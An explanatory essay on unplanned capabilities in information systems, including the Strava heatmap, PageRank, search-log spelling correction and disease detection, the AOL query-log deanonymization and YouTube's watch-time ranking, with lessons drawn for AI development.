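# Powerful information capabilities that arose as unplanned side effects: historical cases and their lessons for AI

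## What counts as a capability that nobody planned?

Information systems can often do things their builders never planned. In three well-documented cases, engineers built search engines to find web pages, recommender systems to suggest items and social networks to connect friends. Within about two decades, people could also use these systems to infer facts about the world and about individuals, to hold attention and, in some settings, to shift opinions. Sociologists, lawyers and computer scientists have studied how such abilities arise, under names such as unanticipated consequences and function creep. Developers of modern AI also find unplanned abilities in their models, and the older cases offer some evidence on how these abilities arise, who notices them and how late.

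The fitness app Strava, which lets runners and cyclists record their routes by GPS and share them, is a small example with clear dates. In November 2017 the company published a global heatmap, a world map on which the most travelled paths glow brightest. Ridevelo's *strava heatmap reveals cycling hotspots* (2017) reports that the map drew on over a billion activities from more than 10 million athletes. The advertised uses were harmless. According to Cycling Weekly's *Strava unveils stunning new global heatmap, showing more than one billion activities*, the company's data helped planners in more than 70 cities lay out cycling and walking routes.

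On 27 January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out on Twitter that US bases were "clearly identifiable and mappable" on Strava's global heat map. Fortune (2018) explained that so many people in North America and Europe track their exercise that little stands out there, but in a war zone almost the only people wearing costly trackers are soldiers and aid workers, so a jog around a perimeter is easy to see on a dark map. Others joined in, including a user who, according to Wareable's *Strava Global Heat Maps reveals the location of remote military bases*, said he had found a Patriot missile site in Yemen. Strava replied that the map was aggregated and anonymized and left out activities that users had marked as private. This addressed concerns about the runners, but the map revealed the bases regardless of who was running around them.

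### Capability, side effect, plan

A capability is something a system can reliably be used to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The heatmap, for example, had the capability to locate bases for about two months before anyone remarked on it in public.

"Reliably" matters because a single success may be luck. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on testing AI models, treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, and a single failed item as inconclusive. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a model M has a capability if its average score m over many questions q and prompts p, E[m(M; q, p)], stays clearly above a baseline τ, and if small changes in wording do not overturn the result. The heatmap passes an informal version of this test, since people used it to find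 many bases in several countries.

A side effect is any result of building or running a system that its builders were not aiming for. Most side effects, such as a data centre's electricity use, are not capabilities, because they don't enable anyone to do anything. An unplanned capability is a side effect that somebody can put to use. Companies often adopt such a capability later and describe it as the point of the product, but it still counts as unplanned if it was not among the builders' aims when they built the system.

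Most of the historical cases come from three kinds of system. A search engine copies pages from the web, indexes their words and answers each query with a list of pages ordered by likely usefulness. A recommender system chooses and orders items, such as books in a shop or the next video, by predicting how a particular user will respond, without needing a query. A social network lets people keep a profile, declare ties to others and post, and shows each person a selection of what others have posted. The categories overlap, since a recommender system usually makes that selection. All three also accumulate by-product data, meaning the links, queries, clicks and likes that people leave behind while doing something else.

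### Unintended and unanticipated

In his classic 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action, the sociologist Robert Merton examined why people who act deliberately still fail to foresee the results. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, notes that scholars almost unanimously credit the article with starting the debate on the subject.

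Merton's first source of unanticipated consequences was ignorance, where the actor lacks the relevant knowledge or the situation has too many interacting parts for anyone to have it. The second was error, which includes repeating an action that worked before in a situation where it no longer fits. Strava may be an example, since removing names is a sensible way to protect individuals, but the company relied on it for a map that was dangerous for other reasons. The third was what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", where people want the result they foresee so badly that they do not consider any other. Basic values, the fourth source, can have the same effect when people do what their values require and do not look past the act itself. The last was self-defeating prediction, where a public forecast changes the behaviour it describes. For example, Marx's prediction of growing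 misery encouraged workers to organize and so slowed the process he had predicted.

Later writers divide the list differently. Mica counts complexity separately from ignorance, while Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, use three obstacles and include values under interest. The distinction between ignorance and interest matters more than the number of items, because an ignorant person could not have predicted the outcome, while someone swayed by an interest could have with a little attention.

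Merton later used "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms, and most social scientists followed him. In 2015 Frank de Zwart argued that this was a mistake. Unanticipated results are always unintended, since nobody can aim at a result they do not foresee, but unintended results can be foreseen. A doctor who prescribes a strong drug foresees the nausea, does not want it, and prescribes the drug anyway. Once "unintended" comes to suggest "unforeseen", people overlook such cases and the decision somebody made to go ahead. As Parvin and Pollock report the argument, the confusion suits academic analysts, because assuming that policy makers were ignorant and writing papers about what they missed is easier than asking why they proceeded in full knowledge.

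Parvin and Pollock apply this to technology with a story about two colleagues in a coffee shop. One is enthusiastic about a city traffic centre that could clear the road for ambulances. When the other raises mass surveillance and the risk of hacking, the first replies, "There are always unintended consequences," and the discussion ends. Parvin and Pollock combined their own encounters into this scene, so it illustrates a habit of speech but doesn't show how common it is. Governments offer firmer examples. *Function creep and privacy*, a Dutch report, observes that security measures after 11 September 2001 clearly reduced citizens' privacy, and that this side effect was knowingly accepted for a supposedly higher interest.

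It is also hard to show that builders foresaw a capability, as Parvin and Pollock partly concede when they say that outsiders cannot know designers' intentions. Foresight also comes in degrees. Even if somebody once mentioned a possibility, the builders may not have expected it or been able to tell it apart from the dozens of others that came to nothing.

### Function creep, and whether it is an exception

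Lawyers and surveillance scholars study the same subject under the term "function creep". Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found hundreds of publications a year using the term and none that analysed it. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". Proper activity means what the system is supposed to do. The change is transformative because it alters the kind of purpose the system serves, and imperceptible because it happens in steps too small for anyone to treat as a change. It is contestable because, as a result, a debate that was due never took place. Koops uses this last point to distinguish function creep from ordinary innovation, which people acknowledge as new.

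Function creep concerns what people use a system for, and a capability concerns what they could use it for, so either can occur without the other. In December 2017 the heatmap could expose bases but, as far as anyone has reported, nobody was using it to do so. Conversely, an employer who starts using records from a door-pass system to check attendance has changed the system's purpose without giving it any new ability. The term "function creep" is still used in law. *Criminal data function creep* (Lageson, 2026) applies it to criminal records and automated background checks.

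In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, the AI ethics researcher Arif Kornweitz argues that the whole idea is mistaken, because developers build face recognition and other algorithmic systems to be repurposed. In his view, function creep is normal for these systems, and calling it an exception flatters the people in charge. He also asks who gets to say what a system's purpose was in the first place. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who calls the reuse of data for new purposes "all but irresistible" because the techniques that identify customers about to change phone company can also be used to search for terrorists. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom uses the term "inverted function creep" for companies that design for the widest possible use from the start and collect as much data as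 their terms of service allow.

The objection is stronger for modern AI, because if the aim is a model that is good at nearly everything, it is not obvious which capabilities would fall outside that aim. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adopts a definition of general-purpose AI that includes tasks "for which it was not intentionally and specifically trained". *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that the people who build a base model need not know what others will later adapt it to do.

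This is partly right. Builders who want open-ended reuse have planned for reuse in general, but they may not have had a particular ability in mind. Strava wanted other people to reuse its data and courted city planners, but no report suggests that it wanted them to find missile sites. Whether a capability was planned therefore depends on how specifically it is described, and a claim that something was unplanned should name the specific ability. Frequency does not settle the dispute with Koops either, because his complaint is that nobody acknowledged the change, and even frequent changes can go unacknowledged.

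### How the abilities get in

In *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Nello Cristianini (2019) offers a general mechanism, tracing present-day AI to three labour-saving choices that researchers made from the 1990s onward.

Early AI researchers tried to work out the rules behind language or vision and program them in, with poor results. Their successors settled for correlation in place of understanding and let statistical algorithms find patterns in large collections of examples. A translation program of the 2000s, for instance, consisted mostly of enormous tables pairing phrases in one language with likely counterparts in another. Engineers who write rules by hand end up with a rough list of what the program can do, but those who extract correlations have no such list, because what the system contains depends on the data.

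Finding correlations takes a great many examples, which are expensive to produce. Engineers therefore took data "from the wild", meaning records people had already made for other reasons. Cristianini quotes a 2009 article by Alon Halevy and colleagues at Google, which attributes the success of speech recognition and machine translation to the transcripts and translations people already produce in their ordinary work. Nobody routinely labels the parts of speech in a sentence, so that task needed paid experts, who were slow and often disagreed. Data from the wild also contains information that engineers aren't looking for. For example, programs that learn the meanings of words from everyday text, by tracking which words occur near each other, also pick up the writers' attitudes toward women and ethnic minorities.

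Designers still needed a way to tell the system when it had done well. Users find it tiresome to be asked, so designers turned to implicit feedback, which treats behaviour as a sign of what a user wants. Cristianini finds an early case in a 1996 paper on web search by Justin Boyan, Dayne Freitag and Thorsten Joachims, who wrote, "we make a design decision not to require users to give explicit feedback". They recorded which results people followed, and reasoned that since users saw a detailed abstract first, a clicked result was probably relevant. The click thus became a proxy objective, a measurable substitute for what the builders cared about. But people also click on things they wish they hadn't. A system trained to collect clicks cannot distinguish a preference from a weakness, and may become good at exploiting the weakness though nobody asked for that.

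On this account, the ability belongs to the whole system of people, data and software, which Cristianini elsewhere calls a "social machine". He uses the term "ethical debt" for the effort needed to put things right afterwards.

Cristianini acknowledges that he writes with hindsight, and his historical argument does not compare systems that took the shortcuts with similar systems that did not. There may be few such systems to compare, because by his account nobody had managed to automate these tasks the older way. An unplanned capability can also arise without all three choices. Strava's heatmap involved no trained model and no clicks, only by-product data added up and drawn on a map. Researchers took the shortcuts deliberately and in print to save labour, but they did not plan the abilities that came with them.

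### Four stages

A capability can be present without anyone intending it or being aware of it, so it helps to date intention, presence and awareness separately. Each case in the history of these systems has four stages.

| Stage | What settles it | The Strava heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Built for one aim | Statements of purpose from the time of building | Sharing workouts, showing popular routes, helping cities plan |
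| Ability present | A demonstration, even a later one, that the system as it then stood could do it | November 2017, when the map went public |
| Ability noticed | The earliest dated record of someone pointing it out | 27 January 2018, by an outsider |
| Ability deliberately developed | Money, design work or instruction directed at the ability | 29 January 2018, by outsiders, and then only in part |

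We nearly always have to work backwards to find when a capability first existed. Silicon Republic's *Strava global heatmap might be too hot to handle for the military* notes that the maps had been public since November and that Ruser "pointed out the obvious", though it was obvious only after he had pointed it out. The date when someone is known to have noticed a capability is only the latest possible date of first noticing, because people who notice something valuable may keep quiet. An intelligence service could have spotted the bases in December 2017 and told nobody.

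The entry for the last stage is borderline. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, published *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) two days after Ruser's post. The guide taught people to use the ability but didn't change the map. Once a company adopts an ability and improves it, the ability is planned, and "unplanned" describes only its origin. Much of the argument about search engines and social networks is about how soon that happened.

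The stages can also come out of order. Someone may describe an ability before any system has it, so noticing comes before presence. This is anticipation in Merton's sense.

### Hard examples

Strava's later history includes a capability that people foresaw but did not want. *跑步APP泄露基地机密？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes an August 2026 Sky News report that found more than 1,300 users sharing workouts from US bases in the Middle East, most under their real names. One US Navy contractor regularly logged runs around a base, went silent for two days, and then reappeared on the app at a local hotel. Six days later Iran attacked the base and bombed the hotel. A special-operations expert told the reporters that Iran was "almost certainly" using the app. That is an informed inference from the timing, and Iran could have identified the hotel from other sources. The inference does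 fit a wider pattern: *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026) says military officials received reports that adversaries had used commercially available location data against deployed US forces.

The Russian newspaper Ведомости (2026), also citing Sky News, adds in *Данные фитнес-приложения Strava помогли Ирану отследить военных США* that the Pentagon had warned of the threat seven years earlier. By 2026 the ability was therefore no longer unanticipated, but it was still unplanned, because Strava never aimed to help an army find its targets. The phrase "when they built it" needs care here, because a company rebuilds its software all the time. If it releases a new version after a public warning and leaves the ability intact, the builders know about the side effect.

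An ability is also hard to classify when a few engineers hoped for it while their employer was aiming at something else. Halevy and colleagues wrote in 2009 that useful relationships of meaning could be learned from the statistics of web queries. The search service existed to supply pages, but some researchers evidently saw its logs as a source of knowledge about language. A workable rule is that a hope becomes a plan once it affects what gets built, as when someone sets a target for it, assigns staff to it or decides what to record for its sake. By that rule, Boyan, Freitag and Joachims planned the ability to learn relevance from clicks, but not whatever else the clicks might reveal. The rule works less well for a company that stores everything in case it proves useful, because the company plans the collection but not most of the abilities that result.

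The belief that a system has a capability can also cause harm by itself. The World Food Programme, which keeps biometric records of aid recipients, announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data firm with ties to intelligence agencies. Kornweitz recounts that Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to the Americans and retaliate. The programme said that Palantir had no access to personal data. Kornweitz considers this function creep, even though the software did nothing new. The fear counts as a harm, but the episode does not show that a capability existed. That would require evidence that the data available to Palantir could identify people.

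When outsiders discover an ability, we have to ask how much of it belongs to the system and how much to the discoverer. Bøge and Lauritsen, in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, report one explanation of creep, which is that users are creative and a sufficiently creative user can do something unexpected with almost anything. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities in AI models, which prompting or steering will bring out, from absent ones, which require further training. Applied more loosely, this distinction depends on how much the outsider had to add. Ruser added a general knowledge of where the wars were, so the ability belonged to the map. Wired reported a larger contribution from the researcher Paul Dietrich, who said he had scraped public data from Strava's website and followed a French soldier from an overseas deployment back home. Strava held the records, but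 tracking the soldier also required Dietrich's own program and a reason to run it.

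## How did search engines come to know things nobody put into them?

The first web search engines held little more than copies of web pages and an index of the words on them. Within about twenty years, search engines also held information about which pages people trust, how they misspell words, which document answers which question and, sometimes, who is ill. Engineers entered some facts on purpose. For example, Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, takes its data from feeds and outside suppliers, according to a court ruling quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. Much of the rest came from links, queries and clicks that people produced for their own reasons.

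### Links became votes

Web authors in the 1990s added links so that readers could get to other pages. Together, the links also recorded which pages many authors thought worth visiting. Brin and Page's *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) describes Google, the prototype they built around that record at Stanford. Matching words alone was working badly by then. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines returned its own home page in the top ten results for its own name.

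Their method, PageRank, treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. The rank of a page A is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

where T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links leaving page T, and d is a constant that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. Each page divides its rank equally among the pages it links to. The definition is circular, since every rank depends on other ranks, so the program starts with a guess and recalculates until the numbers stop moving.

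In a web of three pages, A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Every page starts with a rank of 1. In the first round, B gets half of A's rank, so its new rank is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575. C gets the other half plus all of B's starting rank, so its new rank is 0.15 + 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.425.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.575 | 1.425 |
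| 2 | 1.361 | 0.575 | 1.064 |
| 3 | 1.054 | 0.729 | 1.217 |
| Settled | 1.163 | 0.644 | 1.192 |

A and B have one incoming link each, but A has nearly twice the rank because its link comes from the top page, which links nowhere else. Dividing the ranks by three gives the chances of finding a "random surfer" on each page, about 0.39, 0.21 and 0.40. This surfer follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random.

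The wording of links was useful too. Brin and Page filed the text of each link under the page it pointed to, so the engine could describe pages it had never downloaded. It had downloaded 24 million pages but had found the addresses of 76.5 million. The first result for the query "bill clinton" was a page it had never downloaded, and it identified the page's subject only from the words other people had used when linking to it.

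The people who created links between web pages were not trying to rank anything, so the ranking information in those links was an unplanned side effect. Brin and Page noticed it and deliberately built PageRank to extract it, modeling the system on citation counts in academic research. The method became less effective once people knew about it. Brin and Page thought a personalized version could make cheating nearly impossible, but site owners were soon trading and selling links to climb the rankings. *Beyond PageRank* (2006) measured how often a ranking put two pages in the same order as human judges did. PageRank matched the judges 56.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and a model that combined other features of pages with data on how often people visited them reached 67.3%.

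### Retyped queries became a spelling corrector

People who mistype a query often notice and retype it. If 1,000 people type "recieve" and 900 of them then type "receive", the estimated probability that someone who types the first will replace it with the second is 900/1,000, or 0.9. If 50,000 people type "receive" and 25 of them then type "recieve", the estimated probability of the reverse change is 0.0005. A program can use the difference to identify which spelling is the mistake.

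The program must also check that the two strings look alike, because people often follow one query with another on a new subject. Here, swapping two neighbouring letters turns "recieve" into "receive". The engine can then offer "receive" to the next person who types "recieve", although nobody has given it a dictionary or the rule about i and e.

Twitter's *related queries and spelling corrections in search* describes this mechanism in a working product. If a user types "justin beiber" and then "justin bieber" in one session, the second becomes a candidate correction of the first. If the user then types "selena gomez", the names are too different for a correction, so the software treats her as a related interest. A patent, *Identifying alternative spellings of search strings by analyzing self-corrective searching behaviors*, refines this by giving some retypings more weight than others, depending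 on what else the user did in that session.

A search engine can also learn spelling from its logs without any retyping, because correct spellings tend to be more common than any one mistake. *Spelling correction as an iterative process that exploits the collective knowledge of web users* (Cucerzan and Brill, 2004) reports 4,834 searches for "albert einstein" in one log, 525 for "albert einstien" and 149 for "albert einstine". Frequency alone doesn't show that a spelling is correct, since the misspelling "britny spears" was much more common than the correct "bayesian nets". (Google later listed 593 spellings of the singer's name, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *How Google Searches Spell Britney Spears* (2020).) The paper's program therefore looked for a more frequent string with a similar spelling, and repeated the step. It got from "anol scwartegger" to "arnold schwarzenegger" in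 three steps, by way of other people's smaller mistakes.

Cucerzan and Brill measured how much the logs contributed by switching off parts of the system. On 180 misspelled queries, the full system agreed with human annotators 67.2% of the time. Agreement fell to 52.8% without the logs, when the system relied on a dictionary of about 200,000 entries, and to 61.1% with the logs but no dictionary. The researchers then tested queries that users had retyped, which gave the annotators better evidence of what each person had meant. On these, the full system scored 73.1% and the version without logs scored 44.9%. The logs also biased the system toward popular queries, so it changed "porat", written for "port" in a query about a Chinese city, to "pirate".

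People who retyped misspelled searches did not mean to teach spelling, but search engines had a record of their corrections from the day they began keeping logs. Companies noticed this early. Google wrote in a blog post that one in ten queries is misspelled and that it had built its first spell-checker nearly twenty years earlier. It now uses a neural network with more than 680 million parameters, which can handle mistakes no one has made before by using the surrounding words, so spelling correction depends less on the by-product data it began with.

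### Clicks became relevance judgements

In 1996, *A Machine Learning Architecture for Optimizing Web Search Engines* (Boyan, Freitag and Joachims) described an experiment with LASER, a search engine that recorded users' clicks instead of asking them for ratings. LASER searched about 30,000 pages at Carnegie Mellon University and picked one of three ranking formulas at random for each query. The crudest counted how many of the query's words appeared on a page. A standard formula gave more weight to words that were frequent on the page but rare elsewhere. The third, tuned by hand, also took account of titles, headings and links.

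After 1,400 queries, the clicks seemed to show no difference between the three formulas. The average position of a clicked result was 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04. People were clicking near the top of the list whatever was there, a habit that later led researchers to test whether the order of results can sway voters. Boyan and colleagues corrected for this by calculating where each formula would have placed the pages that users of all three had clicked, giving each group of users equal weight. The averages became 36, 26 and 16, and the hand-tuned formula did best, as they had expected. They then had a program adjust the settings to improve that score. The learned formula did about as well as the hand-tuned one, with weak evidence that it was better.

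In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims concluded that clicks are evidence of which results a user prefers to others, but not good evidence of whether a page is relevant in absolute terms, because a much better page may be ranked too low for anyone to see. Suppose someone clicks results 1, 3 and 7. If they read from the top, they saw result 2 and passed over it, so they probably preferred 3 to 2, and likewise 7 to 2, 4, 5 and 6. Joachims trained a ranking program on such pairs, and for a particular group of users it outperformed Google after a couple of hundred training examples.

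Slides that the U.S. Department of Justice posted as exhibits in its antitrust case against Google show that the company was moving the same way. In *Unified Click Prediction* (2016), the engineer Eric Lehman called clicks a "proxy objective" and listed their flaws. Ranking purely by clicks would promote click-bait and pornography and demote official pages. His speaker's note reads, "Wrong thing to do, but really, really good at it." Google had trillions of examples of user behaviour, so it could predict clicks extremely well and patch the problems afterwards.

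Lehman also gave an example of a fact learned this way. Click data showed that Google was ranking pages with "dvm" in the title too low for queries beginning with "dr". The letters stand for Doctor of Veterinary Medicine, so people searching for a vet by name were clicking on those pages. Google also paid people to rate results, but a set of 15,000 of their ratings contained only a couple of relevant cases, while the click data contained about a million. A program trained to predict clicks had to learn the association, whether or not any engineer had heard of the degree.

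Lehman was blunter at a staff meeting in December 2016. One of his slides in Google's *Q4 Search All Hands* reads, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." The notes explain that Google mostly watched how people reacted to documents. He told colleagues that serving the user was not enough and that they had to design interactions from which Google could learn. Google's *Google is magical* slides (2017) apply this idea to specific designs. They explain that when users click on one of the familiar ten links, they indicate which result is best. They criticize a design in which users had to tap for "more" without being told more of what, because Google could not learn anything from those taps in its logs.

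By then the ability was plainly deliberate, and it had been largely intended from the start. Brin and Page wrote in 1998 that they wanted many users partly because usage data would be interesting to study. That hope shaped what they built, so they planned for the system to learn from usage, though they did not plan particular lessons such as the meaning of "dvm". Outsiders had trouble following any of this because Google told staff, in another presentation, to discuss the use of clicks only on a "need-to-know basis".

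The slides in Google's *Logging & Ranking* (2020) are biased, since the speaker says he is "selling something", namely the importance of logs, to the engineers who maintain them. But a judge who also heard Google's side reached a similar view. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), which held that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly, found that user data improves every stage of search. It helps Google decide which pages to fetch and how often, what to keep in the index, what a mistyped query means and how to order the results.

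One of the ranking systems the court examined is Navboost, which records which documents people clicked after which queries. Google trained it on 18 months of user data until 2017 and on 13 months since. According to the court, Google collects as much data in 13 months as Bing, Microsoft's rival engine, does in more than 17 years. That is roughly what their market shares would predict, since in 2020 Google handled 89.2% of US queries and Bing 5.5%, or about 16 times as many over the same period. The court's comparison therefore measures the volume of data, not how much the extra data improved the results.

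An expert for the government compared 3.7 million distinct query phrases and found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Bing often had no past clicks to learn from when a query was rare. Google's witnesses replied that each additional piece of data is worth less than the one before. The court agreed, but noted that Google still paid to store the data. Google's older systems used up to a trillion examples and its newer ones about a billion, and the company built some of its language models without user data. The court still found that AI had not removed the need for clicks, and its later remedies decision addressed who else should have access to them.

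### Query logs as medical instruments

People often search for their symptoms before they see a doctor, if they see one at all. The health researcher Gunther Eysenbach realized that these searches might reveal epidemics. He had no access to Google's logs, so he bought an advertisement that appeared when Canadians searched for flu, and counted how often people saw and clicked it. In *Infodemiology* (2006), he reported that the clicks closely followed flu cases over the 2004–05 season.

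Google had the logs themselves. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues from Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described the resulting system, Google Flu Trends, in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They took the 50 million most common US queries from 2003 to 2008 and tested each one separately, in nine regions, against the CDC's record of the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The model was

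logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + ε

where I is the share of doctor visits, Q is the share of searches, α is a number fitted to the data, ε is the error and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches percentages onto an unlimited scale. A program chose the 45 queries that together matched the CDC's figures best. On data held back from the fitting, the average correlation with those figures was 0.97. The estimates were ready within about a day, while the CDC took one to two weeks.

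Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season, and Google revised the model. In the winter of 2012–13, the revised model's estimate of flu-related doctor visits was about twice the CDC's. David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy, Gary King and Alessandro Vespignani found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

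Part of their explanation is statistical. Google had searched through 50 million terms to fit 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by chance or because they were seasonal. Ginsberg and colleagues had found one such term, "high school basketball", whose season overlaps with flu's. Lazer and colleagues also blamed changes to the search engine. Google had begun to suggest related searches and to list possible diagnoses for people who typed in symptoms, and both changes probably increased flu queries without any increase in flu. Engineers improving the search page were therefore also changing the data used to estimate flu. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because Google never published the 45 terms.

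The same article found that Flu Trends was less accurate than a projection from the CDC's own figures of a few weeks earlier. The projection had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the queries did contain information about flu, but too little to replace the doctors' reports. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. That year, *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, by Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and S. C. Kou, reported better results than Flu Trends from a model that combined searches with recent official figures and was refitted every week.

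*Web-scale pharmacovigilance* (2013), by Ryen White and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research with Nicholas Tatonetti and others, looked for signs of a drug interaction in individual users' search histories. Tatonetti and colleagues had reported in 2011 that paroxetine, an antidepressant, and pravastatin, a cholesterol drug, raise blood sugar when taken together. The search logs came from six million people who had agreed to share their activity through a browser add-on. The logs dated from 2010, so news of the finding could not have prompted the searches. About 10% of people who looked up both drugs also searched for signs of high blood sugar, compared with about 5% of those who looked up only paroxetine and 4% of those who looked up only pravastatin.

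Part of the gap could arise because people who look up two drugs may be sicker or more worried than people who look up one, so the team also compared drug pairs known to raise blood sugar with pairs that had no known effect. As with flu, the logs were most useful as a supplement to other data. A 2014 follow-up by White and colleagues combined search logs with the side-effect reports that US regulators collect, and found that the two together detected drug reactions 19% more accurately than either source alone.

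In a more ambitious study, *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Using Signals From Web Search Logs* (2016), John Paparrizos, White and Horvitz looked for Bing users whose queries implied a recent diagnosis, such as "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer". They then trained a program on these users' earlier searches to distinguish them from others who had searched for similar symptoms. The program identified 5 to 15% of the cases in advance, while wrongly flagging between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the people without such a diagnosis.

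Even at those low false-alarm rates, most alarms would be wrong because the disease is rare. Around 13 in 100,000 Americans are diagnosed each year, or 130 in a million. In a group of a million, the program would find six or seven of the 130 at the strict setting and wrongly alarm ten other people. At the looser setting, it would find about 20 and wrongly alarm 100. This may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a scan, and a larger share of alarms would be correct among people who already have symptoms.

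A more basic weakness is that nobody checked the diagnoses, since Microsoft had no medical records for these users. *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy* (2024), by Jennifer Barcroft and colleagues, addressed this by studying 235 women whose doctors had sent them to a London hospital with suspected cancer and who agreed to share their Google histories. About a quarter had cancer. Among those who had searched for health topics, a model using searches from up to 60 days before the visit to the doctor ranked a woman with cancer above one without it 82% of the time. This is good evidence that the signal is real, but the sample was small and every woman in it already had a reason to see a specialist.

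Search engines' ability to detect disease was unplanned. Nobody built Google or Bing for that purpose, and people who typed in their symptoms were looking for information. The work that followed was deliberate. Google's engineers built Flu Trends as a public service, and White and Horvitz designed their studies around a use for the logs they already had in mind.

### The logs also identify people

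Researchers outside the big companies wanted query logs to study. In August 2006 the internet company AOL put about 20 million queries online for them, covering three months of searches by some 650,000 customers. AOL had replaced each customer's name with a number but kept all of that person's queries together under it, which made the data useful for research.

Within days, New York Times reporters Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller had found one of the customers. Their article *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (2006) describes how the user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular housing development and for several people with the surname Arnold. No single query identified her, but very few people fit all of them. The reporters traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers. AOL had already taken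 the file down, but other people had copied it first. The company's chief technology officer soon left.

AOL, like Strava a decade later, relied on removing names to protect its users. The logs still connected each person's searches over several months. White and Horvitz needed that kind of record to link an early symptom to a later diagnosis, and the reporters needed it to link a town to a surname. Deleting the numbers that tied each user's searches together would have protected Arnold much better, but it would also have made such health studies impossible.

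Arnold's search history included hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder. She told the reporters that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends, but someone reading the log might have concluded that she was seriously ill.

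## How did recommender systems learn to hold attention?

A recommender system has no query to start from, so it depends even more than a search engine on by-product data. Engineers first used this data to find items people would like. To rank them, engineers needed a measurable sign of liking. They chose clicks and later viewing time, which also measure how well an item holds attention.

### From similar viewers to predicted responses

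The classic method, collaborative filtering, recommends what people with similar histories have chosen. Suppose four people have watched these videos:

| Viewer | Tennis match | Tennis lesson | Jazz concert | Cooking class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | | |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes | |
| Cara | yes | | yes | |
| Dev | | yes | | yes |

To choose a video for Ana, the program first calculates how similar each of the others is to her. One simple measure divides the number of videos that both people have watched by the number that at least one of them has watched. Ana and Ben share two videos out of three, so their similarity is 0.67. Cara and Dev each share one out of three with Ana, so their similarity to her is 0.33. For each video Ana hasn't seen, the program then adds up the similarities of the people who watched it. The jazz concert gets 0.67 + 0.33 = 1.00 and the cooking class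 gets 0.33, so the program suggests the jazz concert next.

The calculation doesn't refer to tennis or music, so it can find links between tastes that no engineer had thought of. YouTube also pairs tennis with jazz in describing its own system. It adds that in the site's early days the homepage listed the most popular videos, and few people watched them. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) point out in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* that viewers supplied better information just by using the service.

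Similarity produces a list of plausible items, but a screen has room for only a few, so platforms predict how the user will respond to each item and sort by the prediction. The engineers' choice of which response to predict has large effects.

### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

For years YouTube chose which videos to recommend by predicting clicks. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012) compared this to suggesting a TV show because many people briefly flipped to it while channel surfing. Some uploaders exploited the system with misleading titles and pictures. WNYC Studios interviewed the YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow about the "Reply Girls", who gamed the system with videos that people clicked on and soon abandoned.

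The remedy was to count the time people spent watching. Suppose the system can show one of two videos:

| Video | Chance of a click | Average minutes watched after a click | Expected minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2 | 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 |
| B | 4% | 15 | 0.04 × 15 = 0.6 |

A ranking by clicks puts A first. A ranking by expected watch time puts B first, by three to one.

YouTube made the switch on 15 March 2012. Views fell by almost 20% in a day, Goodrow told BW Businessworld. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that he wavered between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and were watching for longer. By May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. Much else changed during that year, so the new ranking probably doesn't account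 for all of the increase. But YouTube also reported that total viewing time rose immediately after the switch. Later that year it extended the change to search results.

YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, which Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* dates to August, gives the company's reasons: more viewing was a sign that people were happier with what they found, and it also brought in more revenue. The post says households watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had "a lot of growing to do" if it was to become the most important medium in more people's lives. According to the post, the system favoured videos that led to longer sessions, counting both the next video people watched and the ones after it.

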